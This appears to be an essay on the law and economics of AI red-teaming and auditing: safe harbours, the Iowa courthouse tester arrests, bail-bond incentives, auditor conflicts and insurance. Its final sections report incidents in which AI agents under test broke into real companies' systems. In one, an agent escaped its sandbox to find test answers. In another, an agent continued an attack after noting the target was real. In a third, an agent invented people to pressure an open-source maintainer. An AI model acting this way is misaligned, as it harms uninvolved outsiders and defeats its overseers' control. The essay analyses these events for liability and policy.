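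In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues extended the proposal from independent researchers to professional auditors and added more conditions. An auditor would have to work under disclosed rules, handle sensitive information properly and avoid breaking other laws. They rejected blanket immunity, so an auditor who claimed the protection would have to show that it had met the conditions. Either the developer or the auditor would also remain liable for harm within the scope of the audit.

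The same month, HackerOne (2026) launched a standard version that companies can adopt. HackerOne runs bug bounties, programmes in which companies pay outsiders for reporting flaws. Companies that adopt the standard version promise not to take legal action over good-faith AI research, grant limited exemptions from their terms of service, and agree to support researchers if someone else brings a claim over authorised work.

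HackerOne's older safe harbour for ordinary security research applies to new programmes by default, but companies must opt in to the AI version. According to HackerOne's guide, a company that has opted in can opt out only through HackerOne's staff, and cannot withdraw protection from research already done. Companies that opt in get a badge on their programme page. The launch announcement listed Anthropic and the U.S. Department of Defense among HackerOne's customers, but did not name any company that had adopted the AI terms.

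The largest developers also run their own programmes. In March 2026, OpenAI opened a public bounty for safety and abuse risks that do not count as security flaws (OpenAI, 2026). CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research* reports that Anthropic's disclosure policy lets researchers do only the minimum needed to prove that a vulnerability exists. They must also keep a flaw confidential until the company notifies them, although Anthropic says it wants only to coordinate the timing of disclosure.

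### What a contract adds

A contracted auditor needs these promises less than an uninvited researcher does. Its contract permits it to attack the developer's systems and usually provides an account or special access. It can also ask for an indemnity and refuse the job if the terms are bad. An uninvited researcher has only the developer's published policy, which the developer can change.

But a contract can also make an auditor easier for the developer to control. The developer chose the auditor, may want to hire it again, and can write limits on publication into the agreement. OpenAI, for example, vets the members of its network of outside red-teamers and commissions their work, according to CyberScoop, which reports that some take part for as little as five to ten hours a year. Longpre and colleagues wanted universities or non-profit bodies to approve researchers instead, much as the University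 of Michigan has done for access to Meta's social media data.

For a contracted auditor, the most useful part of a safe harbour is therefore a promise that the developer will not retaliate over honest findings. The auditor can put that promise in its contract without waiting for a legislature. It still has to worry about systems the developer has no right to let it attack, the problem two security testers faced in Iowa.

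### The arrests at the Dallas County Courthouse

In 2019 the Iowa Judicial Branch, which runs the state's courts, hired Coalfire, a Colorado cybersecurity firm, to test the security of its computers and buildings. Coalfire had done a similar job for the branch in 2015. The fullest account of what happened is the testers' own court filing, *Plaintiffs' Statement of Facts in Resistance to Motion for Summary Judgment* (DeMercurio and Wynn, 2026), which relies heavily on police body-camera footage.

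The rules for the job listed the courthouse in Adel, Dallas County, as a target. They allowed "physical attacks", including lockpicking, provided the testers did no significant damage. Court officials did not want the local police to know in advance. Instead, they gave the testers, Gary DeMercurio and Justin Wynn, a signed letter of authorisation, sometimes called a "get out of jail free" letter, to show to anyone who stopped them.

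Shortly after midnight on September 11, the two men found a courthouse door unlocked. They locked it, got in anyway, set off the alarm on purpose and waited. Five sheriff's deputies and a town police officer came. A sergeant read the letter and phoned one of the officials who had signed it, who confirmed the job. The sergeant told his colleagues the men were "good to go". The testers stayed to chat, and one deputy said he wanted a job like theirs.

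Sheriff Chad Leonard then arrived and told the testers that the courthouse belonged to the county, not the courts, and within about a minute he had decided to arrest them. They spent roughly 20 hours in jail, accused of third-degree burglary and possessing burglar's tools. Their bonds rose from $5,000 to $50,000 each. In *De Mercurio and Wynn's Joint Statement on Settlement with Dallas County* (2026), the two men allege that the sheriff did not tell the magistrate who had hired them. Prosecutors reduced the charges to trespass in October and had dropped them by the end of January 2020, according to KrebsOnSecurity's *Iowa Prosecutors Drop Charges Against Men Hired to Test Their Security* (2020).

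One reason the letter didn't settle the matter was a dispute over what the client had agreed to. The Judicial Branch said it "did not intend, or anticipate" forced entry into a building, SC Magazine reported. A law firm hired by the courts to investigate found the contract ambiguous about physical tests after business hours.

The other reason was that the client may have had no power to agree. According to the Associated Press (2019), the law firm concluded that the courts appeared to control security in the parts of county courthouses that they oversee. It was unclear whether that authority went beyond the courtrooms, jury rooms and judges' chambers, so even a perfectly drafted contract might not have covered the building's front door.

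### How the testers' lawsuit ended

DeMercurio and Wynn sued the county and the sheriff in 2021. *Lawsuit over 'authorized' courthouse burglary bounces back to state court* (Kauffman, 2023) reports that a federal judge, Stephen Locher, dismissed their constitutional claim. He was inclined to agree that the courts could control access to courthouses, but thought it unclear whether they could do so independently of officials such as the sheriff. The testers therefore could not prove a "clearly established constitutional right not to be arrested in these circumstances".

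That is the test for qualified immunity. The sheriff had jailed the testers because of doubt about the client's authority, and the same doubt now helped the sheriff's claim to immunity.

Locher sent the remaining claims, including false arrest and defamation, back to the state court. In January 2026, more than six years after the arrests, the defendants agreed to pay $600,000 to end the case. The testers' lawyer, Martin Diaz (not the judge in *Gregg*), announced the terms in *Settlement in DeMercurio and Wynn v. Dallas County and Chad Leonard* (2026). He added that the Judicial Branch, the client that had promised the testers safe passage, had distanced itself from them after the arrests and was immune from suit under state law.

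According to Reason's *Brickbat* (2026), Leonard insisted that only he could authorise such work at the courthouse and still called the testers' actions illegal after prosecutors dropped the charges.

### Clients who cannot authorise the whole job

An AI developer can easily be in the Judicial Branch's position. It may own a model but rent the servers that run it, or another business may operate the product that uses the model. A tester with the developer's permission may still lack permission from the server company or the other business. There are also some tests that no company can authorize. Longpre and colleagues note that asking an image generator for certain kinds of content can be a crime in some places, even for a red-teamer.

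The auditor's best protection is to list every system the test may touch, find out who controls each one, and get written permission from all of them. Telling that many people conflicts with secrecy, which was the point of the Iowa test. The Iowa Supreme Court responded to the arrests by banning physical break-ins and after-hours entry by testers and ordering court administrators to consult local officials about tests. De Mercurio and Wynn say the restrictions have sharply limited the only kind of testing that revealed the weaknesses.

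They have a point, because deputies who expect a test will not respond to an alarm as they normally would. But the courts could have told the sheriff in confidence, without telling his deputies. He might have refused, and it would have been useful to know that before the test began. An AI developer could likewise tell one senior person at its cloud provider.

### The comparison with the power to recapture

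Bail enforcers already have a conditional privilege to use reasonable force to seize a defendant who is out on bail. Like a developer's authorisation, the privilege rests on a contract and covers only what was consented to, which is why it did not protect Ham against Shirley Gregg.

The comparison supports the middle view in two ways. First, it shows that a private trade can work when its members' protection depends on how they behave. Second, the bondsman does not get to decide whether an enforcer stayed within the limits. When Ham claimed that Gregg had consented to the search, a jury decided whether Ham could reasonably have believed that.

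But a safe harbour can be more forgiving than the privilege. The privilege doesn't cover an enforcer who honestly mistakes a stranger for the defendant, because the stranger is not on bail. GitHub promises in its bug bounty terms not to take legal action over "accidental or good faith violations" of its policy. That is generous but reasonable, because the company is giving up only its own claims, whereas a legislature that excused the same accidents against outsiders would be giving up the outsiders' claims.

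### Who decides what counts as good faith

In 2024, Meta and Anthropic offered safe harbours for security research, but each kept "final and sole discretion" to judge whether a researcher had acted in good faith. Such a promise gives little protection to a tester whose findings embarrass the company. Longpre and colleagues called removing that discretion the most important condition of a legal safe harbour.

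HackerOne's guide also says that the company and the researcher should try to agree, rather than the company deciding alone, and should look to best practice if they can't. But it doesn't say who should settle the dispute if that fails too. A contracted auditor can solve this problem by naming an arbitrator before the work starts, but an uninvited researcher may have to wait for a court to decide.

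Clear rules about conduct would reduce disputes. A tester's logs can show whether it deleted files or attacked a server outside the agreed range, while its motives are harder to prove. The rules work less well for audit quality, because the profession has no agreed standard for how much testing is enough. A safe harbour for "good-faith audits" could protect an honest auditor who hardly tested anything.

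### Prosecutors and outsiders

A developer's promise binds the developer. Its effect on everyone else is much weaker:

| Who might act against the tester | Effect of the developer's promise |
|---|---|
| The developer, by suing | Blocks the suit if the tester kept to the rules |
| The developer, by closing the account | Prevents it only if the promise covers accounts |
| A federal prosecutor | Not binding, but helps to show that the developer authorised the access |
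| A state or county prosecutor | Not binding, though it may help in the same way |
| An outside company | Leaves the company's claim intact |

Since 2022, the U.S. Justice Department's policy has been not to charge people under the federal hacking law for good-faith security research. That helps testers, but the policy is not a statute and does not bind a county attorney like the one in Iowa. It also concerns security flaws, and a chatbot can be dangerous, for example by encouraging self-harm, without having one. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, told CyberScoop that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research".

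Circumventing copyright protections can be a crime if someone does it wilfully and for "private financial gain". An auditor that charges $500,000 is more likely to meet the financial condition than a graduate student is, so paid auditors should take extra care to get the developer's permission in writing.

The promises give researchers little legal protection against third parties. HackerOne's framework covers only systems that the adopting company owns or controls. IBM promises that if a third party sues a researcher who followed the rules, it will make known that it authorised the work. GitHub goes further and will not share even a report's anonymised content with an affected company until that company has promised not to take legal action against the researcher.

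None of these terms includes a promise to pay. Longpre and colleagues described their proposal as "indemnifying" safety research, but under their draft a developer would only make it known that the researcher had acted in good faith. That would do little to help a red-teamer facing a $500,000 claim from the owner of a wrecked database.

### Whether the rules help a victim

A private safe harbour does not compensate victims, but it takes nothing from them. Its rules may prevent some accidents, since a tester who must stop on finding other people's data will probably do less damage than one who carries on. If a tester breaks a rule and causes a loss, the victim can cite the broken rule as evidence of carelessness.

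A statute could do more harm, because it could block outsiders' claims as well as the developer's. In the earlier example, a test has a 1-in-200 chance of causing an outsider a $500,000 loss, an average of $2,500 per test. Suppose a $1,000 check of the network connection would prevent the loss, but the official rules do not mention it. A red-teamer who is liable for the loss has good reason to pay for the check, but one whom the statute protects for following the rules saves nothing by doing so.

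Brundage and colleagues would make the tester prove that it had met the conditions, which is sensible because the tester has the logs. Under the FRONTIER Act, bereaved families would carry the burden of proof instead.

A legislature could get most of the benefit of full immunity by protecting testers who follow agreed rules against prosecution and lawsuits by developers, without limiting outsiders' claims. Testers could then probe a model and publish what they found without fearing legal action from the company they had criticised. If a test damaged an outsider's computers, the outsider could still sue, so the tester would still need insurance.

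## Who pays the examiner, and who loses when it is wrong

Even if its client cannot sue it, an auditor still has to think about its next contract, which usually comes from the developer it is examining. A bail enforcer works for a bondsman, who has the opposite interest because he loses money unless the enforcer succeeds.

A defendant chooses and pays the bondsman who watches them, much as a developer chooses and pays an auditor. But the bondsman could lose the whole bond, which is a reason to be strict. An auditor that wrongly passes a model keeps its fee, and is worse off only if victims sue successfully or its reputation or licence suffers.

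### How well the bondsman's stake works

In *The Fugitive*, the economists Helland and Tabarrok (2004) measured how much this stake matters. They used U.S. Justice Department records of felony cases from 1988 to 1996, sampled from about 40 jurisdictions to represent the country's 75 most populous counties. About 9,200 of the defendants had a bondsman, and another 20,900 had gone free on their own recognizance, a promise to return.

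Among defendants with a bondsman, 17 percent missed at least one court date, compared with 26 percent of those who had only promised to return. A year later, 21 percent of the no-shows with a bondsman were still missing, compared with 32 percent of those without one. That works out to about 36 long-term fugitives for every 1,000 people released with a bondsman and 83 for every 1,000 released on a promise.

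Judges do not assign kinds of release at random, so the two groups may have differed from the start. To account for this, Helland and Tabarrok estimated each defendant's chance of getting each kind of release, based on the charge, criminal record, age, sex, county and other details. They then paired defendants who had nearly the same chances but had received different kinds of release. In these pairs, a bondsman's client was 28 percent less likely to miss a court date than someone released on a promise. Clients who did miss one were 53 percent less likely to stay missing for a year.

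The comparison with cash bail is especially useful because those defendants had put up their own money but had no bondsman to chase them. They came to court about as reliably as the bondsmen's clients. Among those who fled, however, the bondsmen's clients were 64 percent less likely to remain at large. Having their own money at stake seems to encourage defendants to attend, but a bondsman also pays to search for those who flee.

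Bondsmen told researchers that they need 95 percent of their clients to appear to break even. On a $20,000 bond with a 10 percent fee, a 5 percent chance of losing the bond costs $1,000 on average, which is half the fee. So bondsmen phone clients before court dates and make some check in regularly. They also ask relatives to co-sign because, as Helland and Tabarrok note, a defendant who doesn't fear the law may still fear a mother who could lose her house.

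Matching cannot remove differences that the records don't show. Helland and Tabarrok looked for such differences in several ways, including a small comparison of people arrested again while free on a promise to return to court. Of the 134 who got a bondsman for the second charge, fewer than 2 percent became long-term fugitives on the first, compared with 8 percent of the 191 whom judges released on a second promise. This supports their conclusion, but the Bureau of Justice Statistics, which compiled the data, later warned that the data cannot establish whether one kind of release works better than another. The evidence that bondsmen reduce long-term flight seems stronger than the evidence for how much they reduce it.

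The bondsmen were also competing with police who were barely looking. Cincinnati had more than 100,000 outstanding warrants for missed court dates, and one man there had 33. Police with the time and money to search might have done much better.

### What the bondsman does not pay for

Helland and Tabarrok counted missed court dates and recaptures. If an enforcer broke into the wrong house and caught no one, their data would not record the harm to the people inside, however serious. They also studied only people who got out of jail, while critics of money bail care at least as much about those who could not pay. *Asymmetric Subsidies and the Bail Crisis*, a law review article, quotes law professor Sandra Mayson's description of money bail as "a system that conditions liberty on wealth".

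A new crime usually costs the bondsman nothing if the client still comes to court. In the matched pairs, defendants with a bondsman were about as likely to be arrested again as those released on a promise. Helland and Tabarrok assumed that bondsmen have no effect on new crimes, so they treated this as a sign that the groups were comparable. If they were right, having money at stake made bondsmen good at preventing missed court dates, the one loss they had to pay for, but did nothing to prevent new crimes. Anyone who wants to give an AI auditor a financial stake should therefore be careful about which losses it covers.

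### A commission for each flaw, a fee for each certificate

An auditor's pay can make it too aggressive or too lenient.

Suppose a developer pays a red-teamer $10,000 for each flaw it confirms. The red-teamer could test a suspected flaw by following an attack onto a server that may belong to another company. Doing so has a 50 percent chance of earning the commission, so it is worth $5,000 on average to the red-teamer. It also has a 2 percent chance of destroying records worth $500,000, so outsiders lose $10,000 on average. The red-teamer will stop if it must pay for the damage but carry on if it is immune. A bail enforcer faces the same temptation to raid a house without checking the address. A commission also encourages the red-teamer to report trivial or doubtful flaws.

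Suppose the developer pays $500,000 for an annual audit, of which $100,000 is the auditor's profit. If the auditor passes the model, it has a 90 percent chance of keeping the client for another five years, which would bring in $500,000 in profit. If it fails the model, the chance falls to 30 percent. Passing the model therefore raises the auditor's expected future profit by $300,000 (60 percent of $500,000), even though this year's fee is the same either way.

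A ban on tying the fee to the findings, like the one in the House bill, is therefore useful but not enough. Brundage and colleagues also note that an auditor may still believe that future work depends on a favourable report.

### How developers choose and pay auditors now

AI evaluators rely on a mixture of philanthropy and payments from developers. Those that take no fee still need access to the next model, and the developer can usually refuse it. Brundage and colleagues warn that this may lead evaluators to soften their conclusions.

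Support in kind can create a similar dependence. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that METR used about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI to investigate an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. The company under investigation was therefore covering a large part of the cost. METR's investigators also used a model from the same family as one that had taken part in the attack. The credits do not show that METR was lenient with OpenAI, and an outside investigator may have had few other ways to do the work.

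Under an accord with the White House, leading AI companies have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by December 31, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) criticizes the accord for not defining who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assessments, so she would benefit from stricter rules. Still, without any rules, two developers could meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality.

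### Weil's plan to make the insurer the verifier

In July 2026, Weil proposed that governments require frontier developers to carry liability insurance and let the insurers verify safety. Developers would still pay for the check, but the insurer making it would lose money if it was wrong. The government would set a minimum amount of cover and make sure that insurers could pay, but it would not have to judge any model itself.

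The insurer would examine the developer, set a premium and require the developer to fix problems as a condition of cover. It could hire the same specialists as a licensed verifier would, or contract the work out to an independent evaluator. Policies would run for a year, and a major change, such as a new frontier training run or a decision to publish a model's weights, would require a new assessment. The developer would remain liable throughout.

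This insurer would stand almost exactly where the bondsman stands:

| | Commercial bail | Weil's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays for the guarantee | The defendant | The developer |
| Who gives it | The bondsman | The insurer |
| What triggers a payment | The defendant flees and nobody returns them in time | A victim has a valid claim against the developer |
| Who receives the money | The court | The victim |
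| Who does the checking or searching | The bondsman or a hired enforcer | The insurer or a hired evaluator |

Bail offers some evidence that a guarantor with money at risk can judge that risk better than an official. Helland and Tabarrok cite a study of New Haven, Connecticut, in 1990, where courts set higher bail for minority defendants than for white ones, but bondsmen charged minority defendants relatively lower rates. Judges had apparently set bail for minority defendants higher than their risk of flight justified, and competition pushed bondsmen to correct for it.

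Unlike a bondsman, Weil's insurer would also have a financial reason to prevent harm to strangers. If a model wrecked an outside company's computers and the developer was liable, the insurer would pay.

But it would be much harder to tell when the insurer owes money. A court knows whether a defendant turned up, and the bondsman typically has 90 to 180 days to find anyone who didn't. A victim of an AI system may need years to prove that the developer was at fault. An insurer that underprices the risk of a rare disaster can look profitable for most of that time. Insurers also lose nothing from harms that victims cannot trace or prove, so they may give those harms as little attention as bondsmen seem to give new crimes.

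### The precedents for Weil's plan

Supporters of licensed verifiers often cite Underwriters Laboratories (UL), the private certifier whose mark appears on billions of products, but Weil thinks its history supports his own view. UL began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers, who needed honest tests of electrical equipment because they paid when buildings burned down.

Manufacturers pay for UL's tests today, which looks like the conflict of interest Weil objects to. He replies that a toaster's buyers are usually the people it might burn, so they want a mark they can trust. The victims of an AI-assisted cyberattack, by contrast, may never have bought anything from the developer. The distinction is reasonable, but UL's survival also suggests that a certifier can keep a good reputation for decades while its clients pay it.

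Weil's other model is the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American car insurers fund. It rates cars on how well they avoid hitting pedestrians, among other things. Pedestrians don't choose the car that hits them, so the example fits AI better than toasters do. The institute is a good example of pooled funding, because it doesn't depend on any one carmaker or insurer for its income. That makes it less like Weil's own plan, under which each insurer would examine its own client and might not share what it learned with rivals.

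Weil bases his warning on the credit-rating agencies. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the companies that issued securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them. They could shop around for a good rating, which pressured every agency to be lenient. Weil expects developers to shop for verifiers in the same way, so competition would weaken verification instead of improving it as intended.

### Losses too large for any insurer

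Even Weil would not rely on insurance alone for the worst disasters. He cites an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, and concedes that for risks on that scale an insurer would have no more at stake than a paid auditor.

He suggests several additions. Insurers would have to disclose their risk assessments and would be liable for false ones. After a catastrophe, every frontier developer could owe a share of the damages, as the operator of every licensed American nuclear reactor does after an accident at one of them. This would give developers a reason to watch each other. The government could share the largest losses, as it does for terrorism insurance. Courts could also award punitive damages after a near miss, based on the catastrophe that almost happened.

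These ideas would increase the money available to pay a judgment, but most of them need new legislation, and some need a court willing to estimate the cost of something that did not happen.

### What supporters of licensed verifiers can answer

Supporters count on verifiers staying strict for fear of losing their licences. Weil replies that for this to work, the government would need enough expertise to second-guess verifiers' technical judgments. With that expertise, it would have much less reason to hand verification to private firms.

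That reply goes too far. Finding a lenient auditor may be easier than examining every model. Brundage and colleagues, who include Weil, recommend an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the body that oversees accountants of American public companies. It could check auditors' work by having a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access. By doing this for one audit in ten, it could catch many careless firms with a fairly small staff.

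Supporters can also use Weil's concession against him. The licensed verifiers in the FRONTIER Act would assess catastrophic risks, which insurers have the least reason to price accurately. A sensible system might use insurers for ordinary losses and publicly supervised verifiers for catastrophes. Weil is open to something close to this, since he says an amendment to the bill could connect its verifiers to insurance.

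### Loosening the developer's hold on its auditor

Conflict-of-interest rules are the easiest reform to adopt, but they leave the main conflict in place, which is that developers pay their auditors. According to a California Legislature analysis, an earlier version of AB 1405 barred auditors from having a financial interest in a client "other than financial compensation" for the work. Almost any rule that lets developers pay auditors needs an exception like this.

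Accountants also limit how much of a firm's income can come from one client, typically to 10 or 15 percent. Frontier AI may have too few companies for auditors to meet that limit. If an auditor worked only for the five or so companies that would need a verifier under the FRONTIER Act, and earned the same amount from each, it would get about 20 percent of its income from each.

Brundage and colleagues also recommend waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors, and would bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in the company they audit. These rules would shrink an already small pool of auditors, because many qualified people have worked for a developer or own shares in one. Brundage and colleagues suggest that recent employees could work as subcontractors on narrow technical questions instead of leading the audit.

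The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve evaluation organisations, has published the AEF-1 standard for independence. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the standard's employment check misses recent jobs and pending job offers, and that the standard cannot stop a developer from using future access as leverage. His earlier post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), describes the members' close ties to the AI industry and its philanthropists. One member's chief executive, for example, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. A past job is weak evidence of bias, but a pending offer from the company under examination is a serious conflict, and a good standard should cover it.

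Pooled funding would go further. Developers would pay a levy into a fund that would pay the auditors. Brundage and colleagues think that even a small levy could greatly expand the field. A levy of 0.1 percent on $5 billion of revenue would raise $5 million, perhaps enough for several thorough audits. They also mention that insurers, or large businesses that use AI in high-stakes work, could pay. They do not yet recommend any one funding model, because little evidence exists on how well the alternatives work. But they would not let the audited company pay for audits at their two highest levels of assurance. Even the lower of these levels looks very difficult to achieve today.

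If the developer still chose the auditor, it could pick a lenient one and let the fund pay. A regulator could prevent this by assigning auditors. A two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories used to choose and pay their own pollution auditors, provides good evidence for combining the two reforms. Esther Duflo and three other economists had auditors assigned to some factories at random and paid from a central pool, with technicians rechecking a sample of the readings. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

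The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much each change mattered. Technicians could also check an auditor's work by measuring a chimney again, while AI auditing has no agreed test for whether an auditor was right. A regulator might assign an incompetent auditor or give in to pressure from developers. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system could "do more to protect AI companies than people". Even so, randomly assigning auditors from a qualified pool would make it much harder for a developer to reward a favourable report.

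### Immunity when the developer pays

Immunity matters more when the auditor already has a reason to be lenient. Suppose an auditor earns an extra $300,000 by passing its client's model, but thinks there is a 5 percent chance that passing it will lead to a disaster and a judgment that takes all of the auditor's $10 million in assets. If the auditor is liable, the expected cost of passing the model is $500,000, which is more than it would gain. If it is immune, the expected cost is zero. If a regulator assigned the auditor and a fund paid it, the auditor would gain nothing from pleasing the developer.

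| Who chooses and pays | Legal position | Gain from passing the model | Expected cost of passing it | Better choice for the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Liable | $300,000 | $500,000 | Fail it |
| Developer | Immune | $300,000 | $0 | Pass it |
| Regulator and fund | Liable | $0 | $500,000 | Fail it |
| Regulator and fund | Immune | $0 | $0 | No financial reason to do either |

Immunity changes the auditor's best choice whether it works for the developer or the regulator, but only the developer's auditor then has a financial reason to pass a model it doubts. The regulator's auditor can be honest without losing money, though it also has less reason to work hard.

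Liability doesn't always solve the problem. If the chance of disaster were 1 percent, a liable auditor would face an expected cost of $100,000 and would still gain by passing the model. In that case, it would help to take the choice of auditor away from the developer.

The threat of losing a licence could replace some of the pressure that immunity removes. If there were a 5 percent chance of disaster, and a disaster were certain to lead to revocation, the expected loss would outweigh the $300,000 gain if the licence were worth more than $6 million. But under the FRONTIER Act, a licence would be valuable only if developers hired the firm that held it. There are about five possible clients, so a verifier that annoyed one of them could lose much of the licence's value without losing the licence.

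Before 2008, issuers paid the credit-rating agencies, and the law protected the agencies from liability. Courts had often treated their ratings as free speech, and a securities rule spared them the liability that other experts face for statements in a prospectus. Nobody can say how much each of these two problems, the payment and the protection, contributed to their leniency. When Congress repealed the rule in 2010, the agencies refused to let issuers put ratings in prospectuses, and part of the bond market stalled until regulators let issuers leave the ratings out. Auditors who threaten to refuse work over liability may therefore mean it, especially if the law makes their work compulsory before anyone has arranged insurance.

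Immunity is more dangerous when the company being audited chooses and pays the auditor. If Congress wants to offer immunity to attract enough auditors, it should first have someone other than the company assign and pay them. The FRONTIER Act would let the developer hire its verifier and would make that verifier immune from liability for the largest losses, where even Weil's insurer would have little reason to be careful.

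## When a test harms outsiders

An AI developer that consents to a test gives up only its own claims, because it can't accept the risk on anyone else's behalf. The developer's contract gives a red-teamer no right to enter another company's server, just as Jon Ham's bond for Tyis Rose gave him no right to search Shirley Gregg's house.

If an AI agent can reach the internet, the tester can't get permission in advance from everyone it might affect. In one 2026 test, a model scanned about 9,000 outside targets before it broke into one. The tester therefore has to keep the model away from outsiders or be ready to pay for any harm it does to them.

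### Anthropic and its contractor

In 2026, Claude models broke into outside systems during four cybersecurity tests that Anthropic ran before releasing the models. According to a September assessment by Anthropic, one outside contractor had built all four tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published in July 2026, identifies the contractor as Irregular, a private evaluator. In each test, the model had to break into an imaginary target. The instructions said that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open, and neither had noticed.

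One of the four cases closely resembles a raid on the wrong house. Irregular had invented a target company whose name matched a real company's web address. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the invented company, found the real one online and attacked it in four runs. It took login credentials and got into a database of live data. According to the September assessment, it also downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. In all four runs, the model wrote in its reasoning that the system was real but continued the attack.

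In another test, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public library from which most Python programmers install software. Fifteen outside systems installed it within about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials leaked from that system to enter the company's live database. In a separate incident, an internal research model broke into an unrelated company's systems, then stopped when it recognised that the company was real. In the fourth incident, in January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task.

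Liability does little to make testers careful if victims never find out that they have a claim or whom to sue. A family knows at once when an enforcer kicks in its door, but the two organisations that Anthropic first managed to reach did not know that anyone had broken in, even though the earliest of the incidents disclosed in July dated back to April.

In July, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of the models. It then admitted in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the set-up of the test environment. By September it had concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly, though it still believed that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents.

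A victim could quote these statements in court. American courts generally don't let a victim use a defendant's later repairs as proof of negligence, so Anthropic could tighten its tests without strengthening the case against it.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data, to look for the answers to a test they were taking. OpenAI (2026) described the test as an internal evaluation, and there was no outside auditor to share the blame. OpenAI had isolated the test from the internet, but the models escaped through a previously unknown flaw in another company's software.

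OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the models ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took full control of one. The models obtained some private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform and copied private test data into a public file. They also used four accounts on four other services.

OpenAI had some warning before the attack on Hugging Face. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using the internet without permission and leaving messages for other agents. The managers who handled a related security incident on July 5 did not know how significant this was. They fixed some of the flaws and restarted the tests, and the attack began within days.

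### The British government's test

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own test in its research environment. It gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools and the test would reflect what a capable attacker could do. Anthropic and OpenAI supplied the models, and AISI switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks.

According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the most serious case, it tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project and invented several people to pressure the volunteer who maintained it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, told GitHub and other affected parties, and helped clean up what the agents had left behind.

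AISI admitted that it had not reconsidered open internet access quickly enough as models improved, and that it had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. It had also misconfigured some of the tasks. The agents took these actions between July 25 and 28, after OpenAI disclosed its own incident on July 21. A lawyer for an injured outsider would ask why AISI had not closed the connection by then.

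### Who has sued, and for what

Hugging Face did not sue, but its chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power and a full record of what the agents had done. OpenAI had agreed to neither when The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* reported the demands in July. It did help with the investigation and gave Hugging Face access to its cyber defence programme. Anthropic promised help with repairs to the companies it had reached. None of these first public accounts, including AISI's, mentions paying an outsider.

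The first lawsuit came from an advocacy group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), which sued OpenAI in California in September, arguing that the company had broken the state's computer crime and unfair competition laws. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports that LASST wants an injunction, a court order restricting what OpenAI does in future. Hugging Face will receive nothing even if LASST wins. OpenAI calls the suit meritless, according to *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026).

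LASST must also show that OpenAI acted "knowingly". It alleges that employees knew about the access or deliberately ignored it, while OpenAI's staff told a security conference in August that the AI had acted in a way the company "did not intend", according to Fortune (2026). An outsider suing for negligence would not have to prove knowledge or intent, because a company is liable for harm caused by its carelessness.

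In November, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that AI agents also got into an Australian government health database and tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library. It also cites reports that several of the companies were investigating thousands of similar events. This suit, too, seeks an injunction, so neither suit will show how a court would divide an outsider's loss.

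### How a court might divide one loss

Suppose a model under test deletes an outside company's records, costing the company $500,000. The developer supplied the model with its safeguards off, a contractor built the test, and the contractor's hosting firm left the internet connection open. The company sues all three for negligence in California.

Since January 2026, a developer cannot defend itself in California by arguing that nobody told the model to attack this company. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes the law, which bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it "autonomously caused the harm". The rule would also apply to the contractor. Defendants can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that somebody else was to blame.

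The law firm Mishcon de Reya expects the next organisation in OpenAI's position to find it harder to argue that it could not have foreseen the danger. OpenAI itself might struggle to argue this, given what one of its teams saw in May.

The developer would next argue that the contractor made the mistake. A business usually isn't liable for an independent contractor's carelessness, though courts make exceptions for unusually dangerous work. But it is liable for its own carelessness, and this developer handed over a model that could attack computers, without its normal safeguards. If the developer didn't check the internet connection or watch the test, a jury could easily find it careless too. Anthropic acknowledged in July that both it and Irregular had missed precautions that might have prevented the incidents, including checking the internet connection beforehand and monitoring the tests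 live.

All three defendants might blame the victim, because Claude got into some of the outside systems through weak passwords and a page that exposed login details. In California, a victim found 10 percent at fault would have the award cut by 10 percent. In Virginia and a few other states, any contributing fault by the victim can defeat an entire negligence claim.

Suppose the victim did nothing wrong, and the jury puts 50 percent of the fault on the contractor, 30 percent on the developer and 20 percent on the hosting firm, which has gone bankrupt. The result depends on whether the state makes each defendant responsible for the whole loss (joint liability) or only for its own share:

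| Rule | Victim receives | Developer pays | Contractor pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each defendant owes only its share | $400,000 | $150,000 | $250,000 |
| Joint liability | $500,000 | $187,500 | $312,500 |
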